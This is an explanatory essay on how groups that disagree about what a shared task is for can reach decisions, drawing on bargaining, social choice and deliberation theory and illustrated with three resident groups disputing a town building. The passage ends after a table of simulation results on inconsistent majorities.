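# How groups can settle disagreement about what a shared task is for: bargaining, voting and deliberation

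## What it means to disagree about the purpose of a shared task

People who share a task can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about what it is for. Two founders of a charity clinic may disagree about whether it exists to treat the sick or to keep healthy people well, but they still have to hire a single staff and keep a single set of opening hours.

Several fields study how groups that disagree about the purpose of a shared task reach a decision, but none covers the whole problem. Social choice theorists study methods, such as voting rules, that turn individuals' rankings or scores into one group decision. Bargaining theorists study agreements that any party can refuse. Social contract theorists ask which rules people with different values could all accept, and theorists of deliberative democracy study decisions that citizens reach by offering one another reasons. These fields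 also make different assumptions. For instance, bargaining theorists usually treat what each party wants as fixed, while deliberative democrats hope that discussion will change it.

In a hypothetical case, a town owns an empty building and has one budget for converting it. Three groups of residents, each with 100 members, disagree about what the building is for. The study group thinks it is for quiet study, the meeting group for public meetings, and the training group for teaching trades. Nobody in the groups stands to make money from the result.

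### Four kinds of dispute

The residents could disagree about this building in four ways. They might disagree about a fact, such as whether the roof will last another ten winters, which a surveyor could settle. They might agree that it should be a place to study but disagree about means, such as whether longer hours or more desks would help students most. If the town let the building to a shop, they might disagree about shares, with each group wanting more of the rent. Finally, they might disagree about what the building is for. Even if the survey were done, everyone knew the best layout for each use, and there were no rent to divide, the three groups could still want to use the building for different purposes.

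Rosenschein and Davies (2017), in *Coordination Technology for Active Support Networks*, classify forms of communication by how far the participants' beliefs conflict and how far their preferences do. This common way of sorting conflicts has no separate category for disputes about purpose.

| | Preferences conflict little | Preferences conflict a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs conflict little** | coordination | negotiation |
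| **Beliefs conflict a lot** | argumentation | deliberation |

When people only need to coordinate, they already agree about the state of the world, what each action would lead to and what they want to achieve, so they mainly need to communicate clearly. Argumentation suits people who share a goal but hold different beliefs. In negotiation, the parties agree about what each action would lead to but want different outcomes. Rosenschein and Davies suggest helping them see trades that leave someone better off and no one worse off, and what each would have if the talks failed. Deliberation is the hardest case, because participants often cannot tell whether their conflict comes from their goals or their beliefs, and may have an incentive to misstate either.

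Disputes about facts and means are conflicts of belief, while disputes about shares are conflicts of preference. The three groups in the town agree about what each conversion would lead to, so their dispute has to be classed as a matter for negotiation, like the quarrel over rent. In the rent quarrel, everyone judges the outcome by how much money their own group gets, and one group's gain is another's loss. But the study group and the meeting group judge a floor plan by different features, and a plan can do fairly well on both. A member of the study group might also come to think that she had overlooked something that matters about the building, which is not how people usually come to accept a smaller share of rent.

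One could reply that "the building is for study" is itself a belief, true or false. The dispute would then count as deliberation instead of negotiation, in the same cell as conflicts that better information would partly resolve. Rosenschein and Davies were designing software for coordination and drew their scheme to show where coordination fits, so the omission does no harm for their purpose.

Practical guides have the same difficulty. In a training handout, the Southern Rural Development Center (2023) divides conflicts into those over data, interests, structure, values and relationships, and puts "differing views on what's relevant" under data. It suggests remedies for data conflicts such as common criteria and outside experts. These remedies make sense for people who want the same thing but disagree about which figures are relevant to it. In the town, an acoustic engineer could measure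 how loud a workshop is, but the measurement would not show the meeting group that noise ought to count.

*Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes psychological research on a closer parallel, "cognitive conflict", which goes back to work by Kenneth Hammond in 1965. Two parties to one judgment task may disagree without any clash of interests because they rely on different information or apply their own policies inconsistently. They are still trying to make the same judgment, though, and the three groups are not. People may also hide the difference from themselves. The forum post *Four Types of Disagreement* suggests that they often present a dispute over values as a factual one because arguing about something objective feels more comfortable. This is one writer's impression, but it is plausible in cases such as planning meetings about "demand" for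 a facility.

### Conceptions of the task

A theory of where preferences come from helps to say exactly what the three groups disagree about. Rational choice theorists normally take a person's preferences as given. In *Where do preferences come from?*, the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List (2010) propose a model in which a person forms preferences by attending to some properties of the options and ignoring the rest. Someone choosing a car may care whether it is cheap, safe and clean, and give no thought to whether it will impress the neighbours, while someone else cares mostly about impressing them.

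The model has two ingredients. One is the set *M* of properties that move the person at the time. The other is a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties against each other. Write ≥ for that relation. The person then likes option *x* at least as much as option *y* exactly when the relevant properties of *x* weigh at least as much as the relevant properties of *y*:

$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \geq \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}$$

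Their example is a choice of cakes, each of which may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Suppose the person ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. If both properties matter to her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. If only sweetness matters to her, she prefers the sweet one. Her weighing relation is the same in both cases.

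Dietrich and List also prove that a person's preferences fit this pattern if they meet two conditions. First, she must be indifferent between options that don't differ in any property she cares about. Second, if she starts to care about further properties that neither of two options has, her preference between those two must not change. The proof assumes that whenever two sets of properties could each be the set she cares about, their overlap could be too.

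The model describes one person in different states of mind, but it also applies to two people. Two people with the same weighing relation and the same facts will disagree about the cakes if one attends only to sweetness and the other only to health. They could also disagree because they weigh the same properties differently. Dietrich and List themselves apply their theory to disagreements between people in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), and in *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) they describe moral theories by the same two features, which properties matter and how they matter.

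A conception of the task can have the same two parts. The first is the set of features of an option that count, given what the shared work is for. The second is a scoring function, which gives each option a number based on those features. Two members hold different conceptions if they count different features or score the same features differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page's well-known mathematical argument for diverse problem-solving groups assumes that all members share one scoring function. The yes-or-no properties in the cake example are the simplest case, but many features, such as noise and floor space, come in degrees. In an earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), Dietrich and List treat options as points in a space of many dimensions, of which only some shape a person's preferences.

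People can agree on a plan but disagree about its purpose. Dietrich and List stress that two moral theories can recommend the same acts in every case but explain them differently. A weaker version of this is common in groups. Two members of the study group might both rank a reading room first, one to improve exam results and the other because poor residents need somewhere warm in winter. They will vote the same way until someone proposes closing the room outside term time.

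The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2023) describes a problem with inferring people's conceptions from their choices. Suppose a person chooses coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which she cares only about the colour of the cup predicts her choice equally well. Swapping the colours and offering the drinks again would easily separate the two explanations. A town that converts one building once can't run this kind of test, so its residents have to learn one another's conceptions largely by asking, and people may answer strategically.

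### The building in numbers

The groups are considering four plans. Three would each give the whole building to one use, as a reading room, a hall or a workshop. The fourth would divide it into smaller rooms for all three. If the groups have not chosen a plan by the end of the year, the council will keep the building locked and carry the budget over. Each group scores these outcomes from 0 to 10 according to what it thinks the building is for.

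| | Study group | Meeting group | Training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Hall | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Workshop | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Divided building | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No agreement | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each group has reasons for its low scores. The study group gives a hall 4 because it is quiet on evenings when nobody meets, and rates a workshop lower because it is noisy all day. The meeting group prefers a workshop to a reading room because it could push the benches aside and talk, which is not allowed in a reading room. The trainees prefer a reading room to a hall because they could do the written half of a course at its desks, whereas they would have to clear a hall every night and could leave no equipment there. Every group gives a locked building 2 because each keeps some hope for next year and would rather wait than see the money go to the use that suits it worst.

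A ranking is a list of the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The study group ranks the reading room first, followed by the divided building, the hall, no agreement and the workshop. Rankings alone can cause trouble, since in majority votes between the three single-use plans, each plan loses to one of the others.

A utility is a number that also measures how strong a preference is, usually by the gambles a person would accept. The study group's 4 for the hall means that it would be equally content with the hall or with a gamble that has a one-third chance of the reading room and a two-thirds chance of the workshop, since a third of 10 plus two thirds of 1 is 4. Utilities of this kind cannot be compared across groups, so the table does not show that the study group would enjoy its reading room exactly as much as the meeting group would enjoy its hall.

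An option is Pareto efficient when no other option is better for someone and worse for no one. All four plans are Pareto efficient, even the reading room, which two groups dislike, because every other option is worse for the study group. The criterion rules out only the locked building, which all three groups score below the divided building, so it does little to narrow the choice.

The disagreement point, as bargaining theorists call it, is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. It matters because it determines what each party can fall back on. Here, the door would stay locked, and every single-use plan leaves one group worse off than that.

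### Acting together for different reasons

Michael Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* gives grounds for thinking that even groups like these can have a shared task. Bratman, a philosopher of action, tries to construct shared intention from the ordinary intentions of each person. Suppose two people plan to travel to Boston together. Each intends that they both go, and that this come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another along the way. Each will keep to the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does. All of this is more or less in the open between them. Bratman holds that these conditions are enough for a shared intention, but leaves open whether there are other ways to have one.

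The travellers can meet the conditions even if they have different reasons for going. One may be visiting a sister and the other looking for work. Their shared intention gives them a framework for bargaining and deliberating about the rest, such as which flight to take.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Raimo Tuomela requires that people who act together in the fullest sense share a group reason, and Christine Korsgaard holds that they must treat one another's reasons as having force for themselves. The entry gives a good counterexample, which is common in parliaments. Legislators from rival parties pass laws together, though each side acts on considerations that the other finds unacceptable. However, the entry also notes that a person who joins in only to control the others may not be sharing an activity with them.

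The Boston travellers have different reasons for the same plan, whereas the three groups in the town have purposes that favour different plans, so Bratman's requirement that plans fit together matters here. In the encyclopedia's illustration, two people each mean to paint a house, one all green and the other all purple, and it seems that they do not share an intention to paint it unless they also intend to make their plans compatible. A study group that would accept nothing but a reading room would be in the same position. The study group in the table would prefer the divided building, or even the hall, to a locked door, so it can share with the others an intention to bring the building into use on terms that all of them prefer to waiting. That gives the groups something to bargain about, but it does not determine which plan they should choose.

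Philosophers also disagree about whether participants have a right to leave. Margaret Gilbert, according to the encyclopedia, holds that nobody may withdraw from a shared activity without the others' agreement, while Bratman thinks such obligations arise in some cases, for example when people have exchanged promises. This matters in a negotiation because a party that may not leave cannot use the no-agreement outcome as a threat. Butterfill (2025) identifies three competing strategies for explaining shared intention and argues that each is right about some cases, so the town need not assume that one answer holds for every joint undertaking.

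Bratman says that a shared intention frames both bargaining and deliberation. In *Pulling Together*, O'Flynn (2015) asks how communities in deeply divided societies could first form such an intention, and argues that deliberation serves them better than bargaining.

People manage to decide together even when they disagree about the purpose, at least in small matters. Nicholas Southwood, in *Contractualism and radical pluralism*, recalls going to the cinema with a close friend. The two disagreed about the nature and point of film, and about art and its relation to entertainment, so they almost always disagreed about which film they ought to see. Neither could persuade the other, but they still saw lots of films together.

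The philosopher Southwood offers two possible explanations. The friends may have agreed on what to do given their disagreement, or on how to resolve it. Or they may have decided without any such agreement, because deciding what to do is different from judging what one ought to do. He has defended that distinction elsewhere, following Pamela Hieronymi, and applies it to both groups and individuals. If he is right, the study group can go on believing that the town ought to have a reading room while joining the others in deciding to divide the building.

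The example shows that such decisions are possible, but the friends had advantages that the town lacks. A bad film would waste only one evening, either friend could stay at home, and whoever gave way one week could choose the next. The town will convert its building once, and a group that gives way may have to live with the result for decades.

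## Why the case for diverse groups assumes a shared goal

If the town's residents see the building in different ways, they might find a better plan together than any of them would find alone. Hong and Page (2004) give the best-known mathematical argument for this hope in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a randomly selected group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. But everyone in the model is trying to maximise the same thing, so the result doesn't carry over to a dispute about what a task is for.

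### How the model works

The model starts with a set of possible solutions and a function *V* that gives each one a number. The solutions could be designs for a petrol engine, with *V* measuring their efficiency. Every solver looks for the solution with the highest *V*.

The solvers differ in how they search. Each has a perspective, which in this model is a way of representing the solutions, and a heuristic, which is a rule that determines which other solutions she considers, given her current one. If none of those is better than her current one, she is stuck.

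Members of a group can take turns searching for a better solution. The first searches until she can't find an improvement, the second continues from there, and after the last member's turn the first tries again. The group stops only at a solution that no member can improve.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) severely criticizes the model but gives a helpful example with four options, which in the town could be four layouts for a reading room. Suppose two members of the study group, a librarian and a builder, are looking for the best layout and agree on the score of each one.

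| Layout | Score | Librarian | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shelves against an inner wall | 1/4 | moves to B | stuck |
| B: shelves against the outer walls | 1/2 | stuck | moves to C |
| C: inner wall removed | 3/4 | moves to D | stuck |
| D: desks spread across the larger room | 1 | stays | stays |

The librarian thinks of moving furniture, and the builder thinks of moving walls. At A the builder is stuck, because she can't take out a wall that has shelves against it. The librarian moves the shelves, which gets them to B, and has no further ideas. The builder then removes the wall, and the librarian sees that the desks could spread into the extra space. If each layout is equally likely as a starting point, the librarian alone would average 3/4 and the builder alone 11/16, while together they always reach D.

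Hong and Page prove a general result about groups like this. They assume that one solution is the best, that no solver ever moves to a worse solution, and that a solver gains nothing by searching again from where she stopped. They add three conditions:

- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it.
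- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are two numbers *N* and *N*₁, with *N* larger than *N*₁, such that *N*₁ solvers drawn at random do better than the best *N*₁ out of *N* solvers drawn at random.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explains the proof with a die. Suppose each face stands for one of six kinds of solver, and each roll adds a solver of that kind. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce every kind, and a group that contains every kind always finds the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly produce at least fifty copies of the best single solver, so the top fifty will all be copies of that solver. They get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one alone. In the reading-room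 example, fifty librarians who started at A would still stop at B.

Thompson and Romaniega both complain that this conclusion does little more than restate the assumptions. Hong and Page also ran simulations with looser conditions. They placed 2,000 solutions on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, a group of ten random solvers scored 94.53 on average, and a group of the ten best individuals scored 92.56. With step lengths of up to 20, which allow more kinds of solver, the gap grew to 96.08 against 93.52.

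In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They then changed the problem so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. On these smoother problems, solvers who did well on one tended to do well on others like it, as real experts do. Groups of these solvers usually beat the more diverse groups, even though everyone had the same goal.

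### What happens without a shared score

A shared scoring function guarantees that the group has at least one stopping point, because nobody wants to leave the solution they all score highest. It also normally guarantees that the search will end. If every move raises the score, the group never returns to a solution it has left and eventually runs out of moves.

Thompson points out that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because they allowed *V* to give two solutions the same score. Even a tie can stop a group from finding the best solution. In a counterexample of hers that Romaniega reproduces, options B and C both score 2/3, and the best option, D, scores 1. One solver moves from B to C, and another moves from C back to B. A third could have gone straight from A to D, but is stuck at both B and C. A group that starts at B therefore never reaches D, even though its members agree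 about every score.

In the town, the groups score the plans differently. Suppose they take turns revising the plan, and each changes it to the one it scores highest. The study group proposes a reading room, the meeting group replaces it with a hall, the training group replaces that with a workshop, and the study group goes back to the reading room. This can go on forever, because there is no plan that all three would keep. Even the divided building, which every group scores at 6, would be replaced, because each group scores another plan at 10.

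The groups could instead agree to change the plan only when all of them score the new one higher. The search would then end, but possibly too soon. From the locked building, they would move to the divided building, the only plan all three prefer to it, and stay there. But if the building were already a hall, they would have to keep it, because any change would be worse for the meeting group, and the training group would be left with a plan it scores at 1. The result therefore depends heavily on where the groups start.

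Romaniega notes that assuming a single *V* seems to confine the theorem to technical problems, and relates this assumption to a debate in political philosophy. On one reading of John Rawls, reasonable people may score the options differently but still agree on which is best. Gerald Gaus thought they might not agree even on that, because people who apply the same test with different standards will rank proposals differently. In Rawls's case, there would be an option at which everyone would stop searching, though the group might never reach it because members keep undoing one another's changes. In Gaus's case, which is closer to the town's, there may be no such option.

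### Democracy and differences of value

This matters for an influential argument about democracy by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013), who applies the Hong-Page model to deliberating assemblies. She holds that democratic groups tend to make better decisions because their members think about problems in more varied ways. She suggests that an assembly might even benefit from having a larger share of people with unusual perspectives than the population has.

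Critics have replied that citizens differ in their values as well as in how they solve problems. If they reject one another's proposals because they value different things, the discussion will tend to stop early. The result will then depend more on how good each person's initial ideas were, which gives experts an advantage. It is also hard to say whether an assembly chose well, because the citizens disagree about how to score its choice.

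An assembly could get past an impasse by provisionally voting for one proposal and continuing from there. But a bad early choice might permanently lead it away from the best solution, and after many such votes, members would struggle to keep track of the alternatives they had passed over. A defender of the argument could also restrict it to problems on which citizens share the relevant values, such as how to keep a water supply clean. That would still cover a lot of public business, though not the question of what the town's building is for.

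The theorem also can't apply to a choice between only two options. The second condition requires that some solver be able to move from the worse option to the better one. That solver would then find the best option from every starting point, which the first condition rules out. So the theorem doesn't directly support putting a yes-or-no question to a diverse assembly.

Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises Landemore's use of the theorem for relying on what he calls an "oracle assumption", which is roughly that people can recognise a better solution once somebody proposes it. A country can't test a constitution before adopting it the way programmers can often test new code. Benson develops a model of deliberation without this assumption. He concludes that diversity still helps with complex political problems, especially in assemblies of randomly selected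 citizens, but that its benefits alone are not enough to show that democratic deliberation is better than every alternative.

Benson's objection is about what people can know, so it differs from the objection about values. The three groups would still disagree even if they knew exactly how each conversion would turn out.

The theorem still has defenders. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai systematically review results on the theorem and conclude that these results generally support deliberative democrats, but also support giving experts a role in some contexts. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases, but thinks that one part of it, which he calls "baton-passing", survives. He argues that baton-passing also works when people who don't share values bargain.

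The town could use baton-passing to work out the details of a compromise. Suppose an early draft of the divided building puts the workshop next to the reading room. A trainee suggests moving the machines to the far end, which makes the reading room quieter. Someone from the meeting group then notices that a small hall would fit in between. If each change helps someone and harms no one, the groups can accept it without agreeing on why the new draft is better. I think this is the most useful part of the model to keep.

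 Baton-passing does not help the groups to choose between the four plans, however, since all of them are Pareto efficient.

### Effort and friction

Disagreement can also affect how hard people work. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi, 2024) models two engineers who work together over two periods and disagree about which of two methods is any good. Each gains from the other's successes, and each will change her mind if she sees results that her own view rules out. Each works harder in the first period because an early success with her preferred method would win the other over to it.

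Let *e* be the effort that an engineer would make with nobody to persuade, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let β be how much she gains from her colleague's output compared with her own. Her effort in the first period is then

$$e_1 = e(1 + \beta e)$$

If *e* is 0.4 and β is 1, her effort rises from 0.4 to 0.56. When both methods actually work, the two engineers produce more on average than a pair who believed in both methods from the start.

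Bonomi contrasts this with disagreement over preferences, which economists have often found to cause impasse and waste. The formula helps explain the difference. If neither party cares about the other's success, β is zero and there is no extra effort. The study group may gain very little from a thriving workshop. The workshop's success also wouldn't change the group's mind, since the group never doubted that people could learn trades in the building.

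In *The Paradox of Diversity* (2018), the philosopher Ryan Muldoon tries to reconcile two bodies of research. Some studies find that diverse groups perform better. Racially mixed mock juries, for example, deliberated more, considered more of the facts and made fewer errors, and politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors wrote better articles. Other studies find that diversity makes people less comfortable. The political scientist Robert Putnam found that people in more diverse places trusted their neighbours less, whatever the neighbours' race, and felt more isolated.

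Muldoon argues that the benefits and the discomfort of diverse groups have the same source. People who have little in common are more willing to question one another's ideas and ask for evidence. This questioning is unpleasant, but it exposes mistakes. In a like-minded group, most suggestions sound sensible to everyone, so the members enjoy the discussion and think it went well even when they have done badly.

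Muldoon therefore opposes Putnam's proposal that diverse societies build a new, broader sense of "we". He thinks that if it succeeded, it would remove the friction that makes diversity useful. He compares the choice to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, while either can safely catch a hare alone. A diverse society is like the stag, with a larger reward and a greater risk, and he accepts that some people may reasonably prefer the hare.

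His explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence is weak. He cites a McKinsey study in which ethnically diverse firms were 35% more likely to outperform their industry's median, but successful firms may find it easier to recruit a diverse staff. He also cites historical examples, such as the decline of science in the Islamic world after most of the caliphate's population had converted, but warns against making too much of a few examples.

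These studies also measure success in ways that group members would mostly accept. Jurors want to get the facts right, and managers want their firm to make money. One finding that Muldoon cites comes closer to a dispute about purpose, and it links diversity to a worse outcome. Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that places with more ethnic divisions provided fewer public goods. Muldoon attributes this mainly to white majorities' reluctance to fund services for minorities, but says that disagreement about which goods to provide also contributed.

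Friction could still help the town with questions that all three groups would answer by the same standard. If the study group demands proof that the new machines are quiet, everyone will be better informed. But if it asks why the town should teach trades at all, the training group may give a very good answer, and the groups will still have no shared standard for deciding how much to change the plan.

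## Voting when members see different questions

A vote can produce a decision even if the voters have no shared standard. Each resident compares the plans by whatever she thinks the building is for, and the town only has to count the votes. But the result can depend on the order of the questions, and majorities can approve statements that contradict one another.

### A majority cycle and the power of the agenda

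Suppose first that the town is considering only the three single-use plans. The groups' scores give these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study group | Reading room | Hall | Workshop |
| Meeting group | Hall | Workshop | Reading room |
| Training group | Workshop | Reading room | Hall |

The reading room beats the hall by 200 votes to 100, the hall beats the workshop by the same margin, and the workshop beats the reading room. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident ranks the options consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785.

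The members of each majority vote for different reasons. The study group prefers the reading room to the hall because it is quieter, while the training group prefers it for the desks. When the hall faces the workshop, the study group votes with the meeting group instead. No single view of what the building is for would produce all three results.

Now suppose the council's chair puts two plans to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. She can do this in three ways.

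| First vote | Second vote | Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room or hall | Reading room or workshop | Workshop | Hall |
| Hall or workshop | Hall or reading room | Reading room | Workshop |
| Workshop or reading room | Workshop or hall | Hall | Reading room |

If everyone votes sincerely, the plan that enters last always wins. A chair who wants a workshop only has to hold it back until the second vote.

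The residents could respond by looking ahead. In the first row, the study group can see that if its reading room wins the first round, the workshop, which it scores at 1, will win the second. If it votes for the hall instead, the hall, which it scores at 4, will face the workshop in the second round and win. But when all three groups look ahead, the three orders still produce three different winners, so the chair keeps her power as long as she can guess how the residents will vote. The town could draw the order by lot, though that would leave the result to chance.

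People can disagree about purpose without producing a cycle. With three voters and three options, only 12 of the 216 combinations of strict rankings produce one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the proportion rises with more voters and options, so cycles would be likely in large electorates if every combination were equally probable. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. In the town, if the training group came to prefer the hall to the reading room, the hall would beat both other plans.

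Cycles also can't occur when the rankings are single-peaked, but the town's are not. However the plans are arranged on a line, the middle one is some group's last choice, because every plan is. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about Condorcet's example.

The divided building changes the result because it beats each of the single-use plans by 200 votes to 100, so it wins whatever order the plans are voted on. The chair could still stop it by leaving it off the ballot, or by asking each resident to name one favourite, in which case it would get no votes.

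The divided building's victory is weak evidence of how much the residents like it. It would win by the same margins if every group scored it 4.1 instead of 6, but at 3.9 it would lose to all three single-use plans.

### Arrow's theorem

It is natural to ask whether a better voting method would avoid these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which methods could turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he wanted a method to meet five conditions:

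- It works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

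Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition. The Borda count, in which voters give more points to the options they rank higher, fails the fifth. Suppose each resident gives three points to her favourite single-use plan, two to the next and one to the last. All three plans tie at 600 points. If the study group came to prefer the workshop to the hall, the workshop would rise to 700 and overtake the reading room, even though nobody had changed their mind about which of those two was better.

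In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about voting methods that always pick a single winner. If such a method accepts all rankings, can choose any of three or more options and has no dictator, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking. No method that meets these conditions can rule out moves like the study group's vote for the hall.

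The political scientist William Riker thought Arrow's result showed that the idea of government by the will of the people was incoherent. Others reply that demanding all five conditions is unreasonable. The second condition is an obvious one to question, since the town needs to choose only one plan. James Buchanan objected that Arrow expected a group to have a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later defended the condition because it keeps the result from depending on the path taken to reach it, as it can when the chair controls the agenda.

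Relaxing the condition a little doesn't help much. Gibbard considered methods whose strict preferences never form a cycle but whose ties need not be transitive. The group might, for instance, rank the reading room equal to both the divided building and a locked door, but still rank the divided building above the locked door. He found that if such a method meets Arrow's other conditions, there must be a set of people who each have a veto. If all the residents had one, the method would rank the four plans equally, and the town would be no closer to choosing one.

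Another response is to collect more information than rankings. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when the method uses the strength of each person's preferences, if those strengths can't be compared between people. The town has this problem because the scores measure strength of preference only within each group. A suitable common scale would make acceptable methods possible. But the groups would have to agree, for example, on whether the study group gains more from a reading room than the meeting group loses, and their disagreement about the building's purpose makes that harder.

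### Voting on the purpose or on the plan

The groups might try to settle what the building is for first and then choose a plan to match, but a smaller case shows how this can go wrong. A committee of three residents must decide whether to keep the ground floor quiet. They agree that it should be quiet if and only if the building is for study and study needs a quiet floor.

| | The building is for study | Study needs a quiet floor | The floor should be quiet |
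|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Student | Yes | No | No |
| Trainer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. The student thinks people learn by talking, and the trainer thinks the building is for trades. But a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

In 1986, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem as it arises in courts. Most judges may find that a contract forbade an action, and most may find that the defendant did it, yet most may also find the defendant not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general problem the "discursive dilemma".

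The majority cycle has the same structure. Majorities accept that the reading room is better than the hall, that the hall is better than the workshop, and that the workshop is better than the reading room. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the three together are inconsistent.

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other methods can't fully avoid the problem either. When the statements are linked as they are here, any method that accepts every combination of consistent views, treats all members equally and applies the same rule to every statement will sometimes produce incomplete or inconsistent group views.

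A group can guarantee consistency by leaving some questions open. The committee would have to accept only statements that more than two-thirds of its members accept. Any three majorities of that size share at least one member, so the group could contradict itself only if that member did too. But no statement in the table has more than two votes out of three, so the committee would decide nothing.

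The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two procedures that do lead to a decision. In the premise-based procedure, members vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, so the committee keeps the floor quiet. In the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the conclusion, and the committee decides against keeping the floor quiet.

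The premise-based procedure gives the committee reasons it can reuse in later decisions. Once it has agreed that the building is for study, it has some guidance on opening hours and furniture. But the committee must keep the floor quiet even though two of its three members think it shouldn't.

The conclusion-based procedure respects the majority's view of what to do and lets members disagree about why. However, Kopecky and Betz (2024) point out in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups* that it may only postpone the problem. If someone asks the committee to justify its decision, most members will say that the building is for study, and most will say that study needs quiet. The same problem may return when the committee decides a related question. The procedure therefore suits a single decision better than a long series of connected ones.

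Members can manipulate the premise-based procedure by misreporting their views. The student, who doesn't want a quiet floor, could vote against study as the building's purpose even though he believes in it. That premise would then fail two to one, so he would get the floor he wants, and the committee would have rejected a purpose that most of its members accept. The trainer could get the same floor by denying that study needs quiet.

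How serious this is depends on what people care about. According to Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, premise-based voting is safe from this kind of manipulation only if people are "reason-oriented", meaning roughly that they care about the group's reasons. If they care only about the outcome, the two procedures lead to identical judgments in equilibrium. In a dispute about purpose, many members presumably do care about the stated reasons, but the student's case shows how someone can care about purpose and still be tempted to manipulate the vote.

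When the committee votes directly on the quiet floor, nobody can gain by misreporting. But whoever chooses the question still has power. If the town votes directly on several plans, the chair again controls the agenda.

The order of questions can determine the group's official purpose if the committee decides the three statements one at a time and lets each decision bind the later ones.

| Order of the questions | What the committee ends up holding |
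|---|---|
| Purpose, need for quiet, floor | The floor should be quiet |
| Floor, purpose, need for quiet | The floor should not be quiet, because study doesn't need it |
| Floor, need for quiet, purpose | The floor should not be quiet, because the building isn't for study |

In each row, the answer to the last question contradicts the majority's view of that question. By asking about the purpose last, a chair could get the committee to conclude that the building isn't for study, although two of its three members think it is.

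Voting on the purpose first would work badly for the town as a whole. If residents voted yes or no on each purpose separately, each would lose by 100 votes to 200. The town would have decided that the building isn't for study, meetings or trades, although every resident thinks it is for one of them. If they had to pick one purpose, the first count would be a three-way tie. Pairwise votes would then bring back the cycle if each group backed the purpose that led to the plan it preferred.

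More seriously, each group's view of the task favours a single-use plan, so choosing one of the three purposes would rule out the divided building, the only plan that beats all the others when residents vote on the plans directly.

### Diversity, polarisation and inconsistent majorities

Kopecky and Betz used a simulation to study how often majorities contradict themselves. In each simulated group, 51 members voted on 20 statements. Arguments connected the statements, and everyone agreed that these arguments were valid. Each member's views on the 20 statements were consistent, but the arguments left room for disagreement. The number of consistent combinations of views ranged from 4,096 with the fewest constraints to 16 with the most. After each vote, the program checked whether the majority's views were consistent too.

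In one version of the model, Kopecky and Betz varied how diverse the groups were. They sorted members with similar views into clusters and used the Gini–Simpson index:

$$1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here, *s*ᵢ is the share of members in cluster *i*. The index is the chance that two random draws from the group come from different clusters. A town with three equal clusters has an index of 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or 2/3.

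In the other version, they varied polarisation, which they measured by counting how many statements each pair of members disagreed about and calculating how much this number varied across pairs. Polarisation is highest when a group splits into two camps that agree internally and disagree with each other about everything.

The table gives the share of groups whose majority views were consistent, out of about 10,800 groups in the first version and 10,700 in the second.

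| Level on each measure | Groups sorted by diversity | Groups sorted by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

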